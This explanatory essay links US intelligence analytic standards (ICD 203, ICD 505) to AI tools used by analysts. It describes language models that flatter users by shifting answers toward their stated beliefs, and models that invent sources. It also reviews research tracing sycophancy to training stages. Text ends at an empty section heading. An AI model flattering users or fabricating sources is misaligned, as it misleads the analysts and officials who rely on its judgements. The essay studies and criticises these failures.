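# Intelligence analysis standards and the demand for honest AI

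## Where the analytic standards came from and what they require

Intelligence analysts turn collected information (intercepted messages, satellite images, agents' reports, newspapers) into written judgements about what is happening abroad and what may happen next. The official or commander they write for is called the customer. In the United States, 18 agencies do this work, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates them. Since 2007, an ODNI directive, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), has set common standards for every analytic product, including standards for objectivity, sourcing and how analysts express uncertainty.

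Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) worry about many of the same problems that those standards address. The programs behind today's chatbots sometimes agree with a user against the evidence, invent facts, or state a guess as if it were certain. An agency that gives its analysts such a tool needs it to do none of these things. The reasons are in the agencies' rules, which officials wrote years before the tools existed, in response to an intelligence failure over Iraq.

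### The Iraq estimate and the 2004 Act

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal joint assessment they write, on Iraq's weapons. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003. Within a year it was apparent that the stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons did not exist, and President George W. Bush set up a commission to examine how the agencies had gone wrong.

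Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons rested on one source, codenamed Curveball. The commission reported on 31 March 2005 that he was a fabricator and that "virtually all" of the agencies' information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from him. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), a notice from the agencies' own research funding body, recounts the finding and adds that officials discounted or ignored evidence against his account, and that nobody passed the evidence of his fabrications on to policymakers. Readers of the estimate therefore had little means of seeing how much depended on him.

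The nuclear case had a different fault. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes. Most of the agencies took them for centrifuge parts, but specialists at the Energy Department thought they were better suited to rockets. Curlee (2026) writes in *What They Want to Hear* that the Curveball reporting and the disputed tubes assessment reached the public while the dissents stayed classified. Curlee, a former CIA analyst who briefed a vice president, counts the episode as politicization, meaning the distortion of analysis to serve a policy, party or leader. In her account, the analysis partly survived, and senior officials picked the parts that suited them. She also faults the agencies for failing to challenge what the White House wanted to hear.

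Congress had already passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act by the time the commission reported. The Act, passed in December 2004 mainly in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, created the Director of National Intelligence and ODNI. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg 2026) traces the second cause, the intelligence failure over Iraq. Several of ODNI's first leaders later said that the two failures together had built the momentum for reform. A Senate staff member who worked on the bill recalled that the agencies seemed to many people to have given in to politicization over Iraq, and that the drafters meant the Act's provisions on analytic standards and an ombudsperson to remedy this.

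Two sections of the Act contain that remedy. Section 1019, now in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, requires the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations, drawn from all available sources and sound in its tradecraft, or working methods of analysis. Section 1020 requires the director to name someone to whom analysts can take complaints. ODNI based the first ICD 203, dated 21 June 2007, on the five requirements in section 1019, and Director James Clapper signed a rewritten version on 2 January 2015. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list whose latest dated entry is from March 2025, includes the 2015 directive and no successor.

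How much the directive changed is debatable. Curlee and Feinberg credit it with a modest improvement, because it gave agencies a shared vocabulary for probability that made it easier for readers to compare their products where they disagreed. They also point out that its ideas differ little from those in a 1949 book by Sherman Kent, who is often called the father of American intelligence analysis.

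### The five standards and the nine tradecraft standards

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of ICD 203, sets out five analytic standards, the last of which consists of nine tradecraft standards. The labels below follow the directive's lettering, with each rule explained in plain words.

| Label | Standard | What an analyst has to do |
|---|---|---|
| a | Objective | Know your own assumptions, use methods that expose bias, and weigh facts and views that go against you. |
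| b | Independent of political consideration | Never shape a judgement to help a policy, an agenda or a particular audience. |
| c | Timely | Deliver while the customer can still act. |
| d | Based on all available sources | Use all the relevant information there is, and identify the gaps. |
| e | Implements and exhibits the tradecraft standards | Follow the nine rules below. |
| e(1) | Quality and credibility of sources | Identify what the judgement rests on and how far each source deserves trust. A companion directive, ICD 206, has the citation rules. |
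| e(2) | Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of the event, the strength of the basis for judging it, and the causes of doubt. |
| e(3) | Information kept apart from assumptions and judgements | Let the reader see which statements are reporting and which are yours, and what follows if a key assumption is wrong. |
| e(4) | Analysis of alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations or outcomes, and name the signs that would point to them. |
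| e(5) | Customer relevance and implications | Address what the customer has to deal with and what the findings mean for it. |
| e(6) | Clear and logical argumentation | Put the main point first, support it, stay consistent, and acknowledge contrary information. |
| e(7) | Change or consistency of judgements | Explain how the judgement compares with earlier ones, and bring significant disagreements to the customer's attention. |
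| e(8) | Accurate judgements | Be as right as the evidence allows, and precise enough for someone to check later. Do not dodge hard calls. |
| e(9) | Visual information | Use a map, chart or table where it is clearer than prose. |

Some of these rows bring Iraq to mind. Under e(1), analysts should describe factors such as a source's access, motivation and possible bias, and the chance of deliberate deception. A description of Curveball on those terms would have looked very thin. Rule e(7) covers "significant differences" between agencies, such as the argument over the tubes.

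The rules also conflict with one another. An analyst who waits for every source will miss the deadline, so the directive lets agencies apply the standards in a way that suits a product's purpose and timetable. The tension between relevance and independence is harder to manage. *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion piece in the intelligence trade outlet The Cipher Brief, complains that customer relevance comes only fifth among the nine standards, on the sixth page of an eight-page document, and warns that tradecraft could become a bureaucratic performance. The complaint has some merit, since analysis that nobody uses is wasted. But the more closely analysts attend to a customer's concerns, the easier it becomes to give the answer the customer hopes for. Developers of AI tools face much the same problem when they try to make a model helpful without making it agreeable.

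A reviewer can check most of the nine tradecraft standards by reading the product, for example by seeing whether it describes its sources. Standard b is harder to check this way because it concerns why an analyst reached a judgement, and analysts can write identical paragraphs for different reasons. Evaluating finished products therefore catches some kinds of failure much better than others. The Act provides for someone to listen to analysts as well as someone to read their work.

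### Reviews, training and the ombuds

Under the U.S. Code, the official responsible for analytic integrity must regularly review finished intelligence products in detail and identify areas of analysis for specific review each year, and may not take part in producing any particular product. ICD 203 puts ODNI's Deputy Director for Mission Integration in charge of these reviews. The Deputy Director sends rating criteria to the agencies, prepares findings for Congress and picks exemplary products for training. Each agency also runs its own review programme and reports on it every year. According to ODNI's archived page *Objectivity*, the office evaluates hundreds of products from across the agencies and interviews senior customers.

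The 2015 version of ICD 203 only required agency heads to ensure that their education programmes properly addressed the standards. A provision enacted on 23 December 2022, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Editorial Notes*, gave agencies 180 days to create annual training on ICD 203 if they had none. Each agency head must now certify every year whether all analysts have completed the training, and explain why if they have not. The same law requires a yearly report on the number and themes of complaints to the ombuds, and it required a single report on how compliance counts towards analysts' pay and promotion. ICD 203 itself contains no penalties, so the report on pay and promotion is about as close as the system comes to a direct incentive.

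Outside inspectors can also review training. The DoD Inspector General (2023), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, evaluated how far three military intelligence centres and US Cyber Command trained people in ICD 203 and applied it, and whether the pandemic had changed their procedures.

Under section 1020, the ombuds hears analysts' concerns and can counsel them, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries into "real or perceived" problems of tradecraft, politicization, bias or lack of objectivity. The listed powers do not explicitly include correcting a product or holding it back. Analysts outside ODNI must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those procedures will not keep the matter confidential. The ombuds keeps complaints confidential except where they involve significant misconduct or a breach of law or ethics. The CIA has its own ombudsman, whose duties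 under the U.S. Code's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity* include an annual survey and a complaints procedure.

Since 2015, ODNI has amended its *Analytic Standards* to make the ombuds a senior post whose holder has no other role in ODNI. Previously, the head of ODNI's analytic integrity group did the job alongside other duties. The ombuds now operates independently, reports directly to the Deputy Director for Mission Integration, and leads the network of ombuds across the agencies.

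That amendment probably dates from 21 December 2022, the date given in another report's link to the directive. The text on ODNI's website has 21 January 2022 beside the signature, but this cannot be right because the text cites a memorandum of 22 August 2022. A later amendment, undated in the same copy, added the duty of annual training. It was most likely made in response to the law of 23 December 2022, which would put it in 2023 or after, but this is an inference. The law expires at the end of 2027. The training clause in ICD 203 has no such limit, though without the law agency heads would no longer have to certify anything to Congress.

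Most analysts seem to accept these standards. Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin (2022), in *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence*, asked 108 intelligence professionals about the parts of ICD 203 and found strong endorsement of every one. In ODNI's 2021–22 survey of analysts across the agencies, 87% felt empowered to uphold the principles of ICD 203, and 83% said their organisation encouraged them to raise concerns. These figures are based on analysts' reports about their own workplaces, though.

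They also predate the events of 2025 and 2026, which exposed the weak point in the design. Curlee argues that ICD 203 binds analysts but lets their leaders suppress the work, and that the ombuds reports up a chain of command that may be the source of the pressure. According to Curlee and Feinberg, the acting director, Bill Pulte, dismissed the head of mission integration in June 2026. The holder of that post appears to run the reviews and supervise the ombuds. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* that roughly 50 staff were removed within days. Citing the New York Times, Palmer (2026) writes in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* that Jay Clayton, director since August, is said to want to return the office to its traditional functions.

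### The AI terms

ICD 203 does not mention AI, and ICD 505, the directive that governs AI in the agencies, dates from January 2025. But the connection between analytic standards and AI is older. In 2023, IARPA used the Curveball story to explain why it was funding software that would point analysts to evidence they had missed.

A **language model** is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers to fit an enormous body of writing. If an analyst gives it forty cables about a border garrison and asks for a summary, it will produce a page that looks like a good summary, and usually it is one. But this kind of training rewards likely text, which can be false. From here on, "AI tool" means a language model together with any search or document system attached to it.

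Developers then **train the model on human preferences**. Raters choose the better of two answers to the same question, and a separate program learns from these choices to give every answer a score, *r*. It commonly assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean an even chance and a one-point lead means about 73%. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. For example, raters might compare two drafts about ships leaving a naval base, one firmly calling it an exercise and the other explaining that the images are not enough to tell. If raters tend to choose the firm draft, the model learns to give firmer answers whatever the images show, because the score reflects truth only as far as raters can recognise it and prefer it.

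**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear, and preference training is one plausible cause, since people often like being agreed with. An analyst asks whether a convoy is carrying supplies or preparing an attack, and the tool answers that it is probably carrying supplies. She types that her branch chief is sure it is an attack. She has added no evidence about the convoy, and the tool now finds an attack more likely. (A chief's opinion can be evidence of a sort, if he has seen reports that the tool has not. The fault lies in moving further than that possibility justifies.)

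**Confabulation**, which many people call hallucination, is the fluent statement of something false or unsupported as fact. For example, a tool asked for the source of a claim about a missile test might cite an intelligence report that no agency ever issued, complete with a plausible date and serial number. The customer would then be relying on a source that provides no real evidence, as with Curveball, although Curveball meant to deceive and the tool may have no intention at all.

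**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a tool gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events, such as ceasefires holding for a month, about 70 of them should happen. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so a single miss proves little. It is also not enough by itself, because a tool that gave every country the average chance of a coup could be well calibrated but useless to a customer who wants to know which government is in danger.

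Honesty means asserting only what the speaker takes to be true and not creating false impressions, whereas accuracy means being right. Suppose two analysts, Reed and Marsh, study the same evidence on a neighbouring army and both conclude that it will not mobilise. Reed reports that conclusion. Marsh knows that his customer expects a mobilisation, so he predicts one. The army mobilises the next week. Reed was honest but wrong, as was any analyst who sincerely believed Curveball and wrote accordingly. Reviewers who scored only the outcome would prefer Marsh, whose dishonest prediction turned out to be right.

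That would be a bad lesson to draw about Marsh, because he will again follow the customer's guess in his next report, and that guess will not always be correct. The word "honest" does not appear in ICD 203. Marsh broke standard b, on independence, rather than rule e(8), on accuracy, and nothing in his report would reveal it.

It is also unclear what it means for an AI model to believe something. A workable substitute for its belief is the answer it gives when nothing in the question hints at a preferred one. An evaluator can give the tool the same evidence several times, changing only what the user appears to believe, and see whether its judgement changes, whereas nobody can rerun Marsh with a different customer.

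## How rules for analysts come to apply to AI tools

ICD 203 sets duties for people and for the products they write, so it affects AI tools indirectly, through the analysts who use them. Suppose an analyst asks a tool to summarise thirty reports on a foreign port and pastes one paragraph of the answer into her draft. If that paragraph presents a rumour as fact, the product breaks rule e(3), on keeping information separate from judgements, just as it would if she had written the paragraph herself, and she is responsible for the error.

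An agency's duty to buy or build tools that make such mistakes less likely comes from ICD 505, the directive on AI in the agencies, not from ICD 203. It takes up a couple of sentences in a long document mostly about other things.

### What ICD 505 requires

Section D.7.c of ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tells agencies to design and deploy their AI, when relevant, "to enable IC personnel to adhere to analytic standards", including ICD 203 and ICD 206 ("IC" is the intelligence community of 18 agencies). The word "enable" means that an AI tool must leave the analyst able to meet the nine tradecraft standards, but does not have to meet them itself. This requirement is weaker, but it still rules out some tools. For example, a tool that summarises reports without identifying them fails, because an analyst cannot describe the credibility of a source she cannot find.

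It is less clear how the rules apply to a flattering tool, one that leans towards whatever its user believes. An analyst can in principle reach an objective judgement while using such a tool, so a developer could argue that it still "enables" her to comply. The directive prohibits unlawful discriminatory bias in AI, but for analytic bias it refers the reader to ICD 203, which covers what analysts must do about their own biases. Neither directive clearly covers a tool's bias towards its user's beliefs.

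The only practical step attached to D.7.c requires agencies to give AI tools data, and to give people the tools' output, under an existing information-sharing principle known as the "responsibility to provide". This helps with standard d, on using all available sources, but there is no similar step for uncertainty or independence. In the text as first signed, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, the directive's closing list of responsibilities assigns audits, model registration, classification and training to named officials but does not mention analytic standards. A chief AI officer for all the agencies is accountable for the directive as a whole, and the office that runs the ICD 203 reviews has only an advisory role.

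Under other sections of the directive, people who use AI remain responsible and accountable for any analysis or decision they derive from it, and they must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace its findings. Agencies must also tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies can withhold this notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. The directive does not define "substantially influenced". The term presumably covers drafting an analyst's main judgement but not correcting her grammar. It is unclear whether it covers a search tool that selected, from four hundred reports, the twelve she read.

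The rules on auditing are fairly loose. An agency must be able to audit its AI for performance and compliance with guidance, must do so periodically, and must let its own personnel verify the results. It must also test for unexpected shifts in performance, at intervals it chooses, and have a process for dealing with inaccurate output. An agency could use these audits to test its tools for sycophancy, but nothing requires it to.

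AI that is free to the public is also partly exempt if the agency uses it on the same terms as everyone else, has not modified it, and follows the law and existing policy. A paid subscription does not qualify. Exempt tools are subject only to section D.5.b, which sets up a common framework for managing AI risk, and not to D.7.c or the rules on notice, audits and the right to reject findings. An analyst who uses a free chatbot for background on a country's grain harvest is still bound by ICD 203, but her agency has no duty under ICD 505 to find out whether the chatbot helps her comply.

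### Whether ICD 505 is still in force

The director signed ICD 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. ODNI later made a technical amendment to reflect executive orders Trump signed on 20 January, removing the role of the agencies' diversity chief but leaving the wording of D.7.c unchanged. ODNI still listed ICD 505 among its directives in April 2026.

The status of ICD 505 has been less clear since June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, rescinds National Security Memorandum-25, President Biden's October 2024 order on AI, along with "associated guidance". ICD 505 relies on that order and its companion framework for its list of restricted uses, its minimum risk practices and its rules on impact assessments. The new memorandum does not mention ICD 505. "Associated guidance" could be read to include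 it, but more naturally means the companion framework. ICD 505 also cites the National Security Act and a 2023 intelligence authorisation law as its authority, and a president cannot repeal either by memorandum. It is therefore probably still in force, but without the risk rules it took from the rescinded order and framework.

This gap matters most for free public tools, because only section D.5.b applied to them, and that section takes its minimum content from the rescinded documents.

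The Director of National Intelligence has a statutory duty to keep up-to-date rules on how the agencies buy, build and use AI, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2026), a private summary of the U.S. Code. The statute does not specify what those rules contain, and they are due for revision. NSPM-11 called for a new governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September, and for agencies to bring their own policies into line afterwards. ODNI was already working to align systems and policies across the agencies and with the Defense Department, according to Defense One (2026). No revised ICD 505 seems to have become public by early October.

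D.7.c connects an AI tool's requirements to the analytic standards, and a revision could easily drop it. NSPM-11 requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Under that definition, a tool that agrees with its user is unreliable only if someone has required it not to agree. Without D.7.c, ICD 203 would still bind the finished product, but no AI rule would oblige agencies to choose tools with the analytic standards in mind.

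### AI at the CIA

Agencies are adopting AI before the rules are settled. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (17 April 2026) reported that the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report without human involvement, possibly the first of its kind. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would have "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years.

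He also said that the co-workers would not do the thinking. According to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026), he expects them to help analysts draft and edit judgements, and to pick out trends for people to review. But drafting probably cannot be separated so neatly from thinking, because whoever writes the first draft chooses the main point and decides which evidence goes near the top. An analyst who then edits the wording has already accepted many of those choices.

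A report without a human author fits awkwardly into both directives. Rule e(3) separates the underlying information from the analyst's assumptions and judgements, but such a report has no analyst. ICD 505 holds personnel accountable for analysis derived from AI, so if the report went to a customer, somebody at the agency would be responsible for it, possibly an official who had read it once. The directive does not specify how much that person must check first.

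Much of AI's influence on analysis comes before anyone starts to write. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that the National Security Agency uses software to identify speakers and translate speech in more than 90 languages, so that analysts see only the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. It also reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. Ellis has said that CIA analysts are experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them. The article lists open questions, including how much confidence should accompany a machine-generated insight and how to distinguish AI synthesis from human judgement. These questions are close to those covered by rules e(2) and e(3), which analysts have had to follow for years, but the agencies have not yet agreed how to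 apply the rules to AI.

Agencies are under pressure to adopt AI fast. NSPM-11 gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly take on the most advanced models from several vendors. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has said that the agency will take "smart risks" and correct its course as it goes. That could work well enough if the agency can tell when it has gone wrong, which for analytic tools requires some way to measure them against the standards.

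### The Multisource AI Scorecard Table

In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021), which predates today's chatbots, Blasch, Sung and Nguyen turned the nine tradecraft standards into a checklist for AI systems, known as MAST. They adapted it from a form that the Department of Homeland Security used to grade human analysts. The three worked for the Air Force, Homeland Security and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

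An evaluator scores the system on each standard as 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) or 3 (excellent). A 0 means the system provides nothing that would help meet the standard, and a 3 means the system meets it. The evaluator looks at the documentation as well as the output. For example, to earn a "good" for separating information from judgement, a program that sorts reports into topics and summarises each one would state how many reports a summary came from and link to them. Its developers would also supply papers describing the training data, the type of model and the assumptions behind both. Developers can use a low score to identify the stage of their work that needs attention.

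Blasch and colleagues illustrated the method on three existing systems, using earlier reports of user testing. They call the examples notional, so the scores below are demonstrations, not trial results. ACT links chat messages to moving objects in surveillance video. WATCHMAN searches and combines many kinds of documents and imagery about a region.

| Tradecraft standard | ACT | WATCHMAN | Grounds for WATCHMAN's score |
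|---|---|---|---|
| e(1) Sources | 3 | 3 | Over 30 sources, with information on credibility |
| e(2) Uncertainty | 2 | 2 | Includes the machine's uncertainty; people enter their own by hand |
| e(3) Information and judgement | 1 | 3 | Analysts can mark their changes to AI results |
| e(4) Alternatives | 0 | 3 | Provides the top 20 assessments |
| e(5) Relevance | 2 | 3 | Tailored to the user's needs |
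| e(6) Argument | 2 | 3 | Uses high-order Bayesian methods |
| e(7) Change or consistency | 2 | 3 | Gives details for near-real-time production |
| e(8) Accuracy | 3 | 2 | Provides some narratives based on several kinds of source |
| e(9) Visual information | 2 | 3 | Users can define their own display |

ACT's scores add up to 17 out of 27, but the total doesn't show that it scored zero for alternatives. Blasch and colleagues consider the zero acceptable because someone monitoring a site in real time doesn't have time to compare options. They let the user decide what level is good enough.

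The right-hand column shows how much a standard can change when it is applied to software instead of analysts. Rule e(4) calls for an assessment of other plausible explanations. A ranked list of twenty results received full marks, even though it may contain no rival explanation. Rule e(6) is about whether an argument is coherent, but a system can use Bayesian methods (which update probabilities as evidence comes in) and still produce a poor argument. ACT scored 3 for accuracy partly because operators could check its output by eye, which is useful but does not provide a measured error rate.

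MAST covers the nine tradecraft standards but omits the four standards that come before them, including objectivity and independence from political consideration. A tool that shifted its answers to please its user could therefore score 27 out of 27, and pleasing the user might even raise its score for relevance.

In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2024), Salehi, Ba, Kim and colleagues, including Sung and Blasch, tested whether systems with high MAST scores are better to work with. They built two simulated systems, one for checking identities at a security screening point and one for summarising text for an investigative report, each in a version designed to score low on MAST and a version designed to score high. They had 177 people with relevant expertise use and rate the systems. The versions designed to score high generally received higher MAST ratings,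 and these ratings correlated strongly with people's trust in the system. But higher ratings did not necessarily go with better joint performance by the person and the system.

This result is mixed for MAST, and perhaps slightly worrying. Some of the correlation may reflect how much participants liked a tool overall, since they supplied both kinds of rating. If the correlation is real, features such as source links and displays of uncertainty make people trust a tool more, whether or not people make fewer mistakes with it. An agency that bought tools based on their MAST scores might end up with analysts who were more trusting but no more accurate. MAST seems more useful as a list of questions to ask a developer than as a test that tools must pass.

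### Proposals to amend ICD 203

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) proposed changing the directive. McMahon, a senior government analyst who wrote the paper as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, worked out what an AI tool would need to do to satisfy two of the nine rules, e(3) and e(4). He concluded that it had become unclear who owned the analysis.

He first considered whether the existing text was enough. Rule e(1) requires analysts to describe their "methodologies", which an analyst could use to disclose what part an AI tool played. But he pointed out that she may not know what that part was. If software filtered, translated or ranked the material before it reached her, any statement she makes about AI use will be incomplete. The standard of objectivity could also stretch to cover AI, since it warns analysts about the influence of existing judgements, though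 it was written with earlier reports and colleagues in mind.

McMahon would therefore add a paragraph under "Objective". It would require analysts who use generative AI to inform a judgement to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He deliberately excluded the processing of large volumes of data from this requirement, since disclosure there would be impractical. He also wanted a standing working group on AI and analytic standards, AI training for everyone in the agencies, and a "pre-mortem". In the pre-mortem, one committee would imagine how analysts will use a tool in a crisis, and another would work out how that use could lead to an intelligence failure.

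Other policies have since required some of this. ICD 505, signed seven months later, made personnel accountable for analysis derived from AI. NSPM-11 ordered a training curriculum on what current AI can and cannot do. That leaves McMahon's demand for independent judgement, which would be as hard to enforce as standard b, since an analyst can adopt the tool's view and find reasons for it afterwards.

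The Cipher Brief's essay *Sustaining Decision Advantage* proposes extending the description of sources and methods to cover the data that went into the AI, the prompts, and the reasons for choosing one model over another. It would also build the standards into the tools, set common rules for using AI to test rival hypotheses, and require dashboards to show uncertainty as written reports do. The essay credits ICD 505 with starting to close the gap. Citation rules have also changed slightly. Federal News Network reported on an ODNI standard of 2 December 2024 that covers how agencies cite public and commercial data, including AI-powered services.

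Of the two, the proposal to keep prompts looks more useful for honesty. McMahon's amendment would tell analysts how to think, whereas saved prompts would give a reviewer something to check. She could see whether the analyst had typed "explain why the convoy is preparing an attack" or "what is the convoy doing?", and could run the question again with the hint removed. It would not be a perfect test. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a vendor may have replaced the model by the time anyone looks, so the record would need the version as well as the wording. Storing all of this has a cost, and analysts who know that a reviewer may read their prompts might stop trying out unpopular ideas. (Limiting the review to prompts behind major judgements would reduce both problems.)

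Neither proposal puts anyone in charge of checking whether agency tools meet D.7.c. The Deputy Director for Mission Integration would be the obvious choice, but that office may have little spare capacity after the dismissals in June.

### How well people catch AI errors

ICD 505 and McMahon's amendment both rely on a person noticing when the AI is wrong. McMahon cites evidence that people often don't. His best-known example is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, which describes an experiment with 758 management consultants. In one task, consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers designed the task so that the AI, GPT-4, would tend to give a plausible wrong answer, while a careful reader of the notes could find the right one.

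Consultants working without AI answered correctly about 84% of the time, compared with 60% to 70% for those using it. A short training session on the tool did not help. Graders still tended to rate the AI users' written advice more highly, even when it was wrong, which should concern anyone who evaluates intelligence by reading finished products.

These figures may not apply directly to intelligence work. The participants were consultants who did not have to follow ICD 203, and an intelligence product normally passes through supervisors and colleagues before it reaches a customer. Current models are also far better than GPT-4 was in 2023, and would probably solve that task. But better models do not necessarily solve the problem of oversight. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), which McMahon also cites, Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters AI advice of varying quality on job applications.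 Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker one.

The share of summaries that reach the customer with errors is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that analysts miss. As a hypothetical example, suppose a tool gets 5% of its summaries wrong and analysts catch 60% of the errors. Then 2% of summaries go out wrong (5% × 0.4). If the agency buys a better tool that gets only 2.5% wrong, but the analysts relax and catch only 20% of the errors, 2% still go out wrong (2.5% × 0.8). An agency that tracked only the tool's accuracy would believe it had halved the errors reaching its customers.

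The audits in ICD 505 cover the AI's performance. To learn how many errors its analysts catch, an agency would have to plant known mistakes in a tool's output during ordinary work and count how many they find.

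## Independence from the customer's wishes and the problem of flattering AI

Standard b of ICD 203 forbids assessments "shaped for" the benefit of one audience, agenda or policy view. ODNI wrote the rule for people. Applied to an AI tool, it means the answer should not change when only the user's stated opinion, rank or hopes change.

Suppose an analyst asks a tool how likely a general is to defect. She should get the same probability whether she mentions that she doubts it, that her director is sure of it, or that the White House hopes it will happen. Hopes are not evidence about what the general will do, so they should not change the answer at all. Opinions are harder to handle because they can be evidence. If the director has read only the cables the tool already has, the director's opinion should change the answer very little, but a tool that ignored every opinion would sometimes ignore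 useful evidence.

### What a tool's agreement is worth

An analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that a foreign ministry is hiding a second weapons laboratory. She puts the hypothesis to an AI tool, which agrees with it. How much this should raise her confidence depends on how often the tool would have agreed if she had been wrong.

Suppose an analyst thinks a hypothesis is 60% likely to be true, and her tool agrees with 90% of true hypotheses and 30% of false ones. In 100 such cases, the tool would agree with 54 of the 60 true hypotheses and 12 of the 40 false ones. Since 54 of those 66 agreements are correct, she can justifiably raise her estimate to about 82% when the tool agrees.

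Now suppose the tool agrees 90% of the time either way. It agrees in 54 of the true cases and 36 of the false ones, and 54 out of 90 is 60%, exactly where she started. Bayes' rule gives the general result:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if true ÷ chance of agreement if false)

Her starting odds are 1.5 to 1. The discriminating tool multiplies them by three and the flattering tool by one. The table adds two other hypothetical tools and shows what she should conclude when each one disagrees.

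| Tool | Agrees if true | Agrees if false | Her estimate after agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 90% | 30% | 82% | 18% |
| Partly flattering | 90% | 75% | 64% | 38% |
| Flattering | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Contrarian | 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% |

She cannot tell which tool she has from one answer that agrees with her. Over many questions, the flattering tool would agree with her 90% of the time and the discriminating one only 66%, so she may well prefer the flattering one. If she treats its agreement as real support, she will write 82% where her evidence supports 60%. People seem to make this mistake. *SWAY* (2026), which proposes a measure of sycophancy, cites findings that models reinforce false beliefs and make users more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

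### How training on approval produces agreement

Preference training turns raters' choices into a score and adjusts the model to raise it, so the model can learn to agree with users if raters prefer answers that do. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label how the two answers differed in each of 15,000 such choices. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which the rater chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

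The scoring program can learn the same preference. When users had stated a misconception, the program used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model, scored a persuasive answer agreeing with them above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions it still lost 45% of the time. Crowd-workers who did not hold the misconception also sometimes chose the agreeing answer, and they preferred the truth less reliably as the questions got harder. Vanity is therefore only part of the cause, since a rater without expertise or a way to look things up may find the wrong answer convincing.

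Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a mild bias among raters can become a large change in behaviour. Suppose raters compare an answer that endorses a user's mistake with one that corrects it, and choose the endorsement 73% of the time. Under the usual formula, endorsements then score one point higher. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and in the simplest case, where all endorsements share one score and all corrections another, the result is:

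new odds of endorsing = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

Here β represents how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. A model that initially endorsed the mistake 30% of the time would endorse it 54% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2, while one that started at 1% would reach only about 3% and 7%. Preference training therefore does the most damage where the model was already unsure, as it is on most questions that merit an intelligence assessment.

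Raters are not always biased toward sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues used public scoring programs to score answers to questions that each contained a false belief. For each question, they compared 64 answers that endorsed the belief with 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting high-scoring answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

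More recent work suggests that preference training may not be the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of small open models. Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a model on example requests paired with good answers. By the end of that stage, the models already had at least 92% of their sycophancy score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The earlier fine-tuning had a much larger effect on some measures. It raised OLMo 3's score from 53% to 84% on a test of how far a model protects a user's self-image when giving advice.

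*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces two kinds of sycophancy to different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to a claim in the prompt, and deferred more when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Dropping an answer because the user objects was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every model after further training.

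The two papers partly conflict. In all three model families that Yang and colleagues tested, the text-prediction model gave up correct answers under rebuttal more often than the finished one did. The tests differ enough that both results could be right. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues used an objection that gave no reason. Both also studied small open models, and large commercial ones may have become sycophantic in a different way. An agency therefore has to test a tool for sycophancy even if its developer avoided human ratings.

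### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

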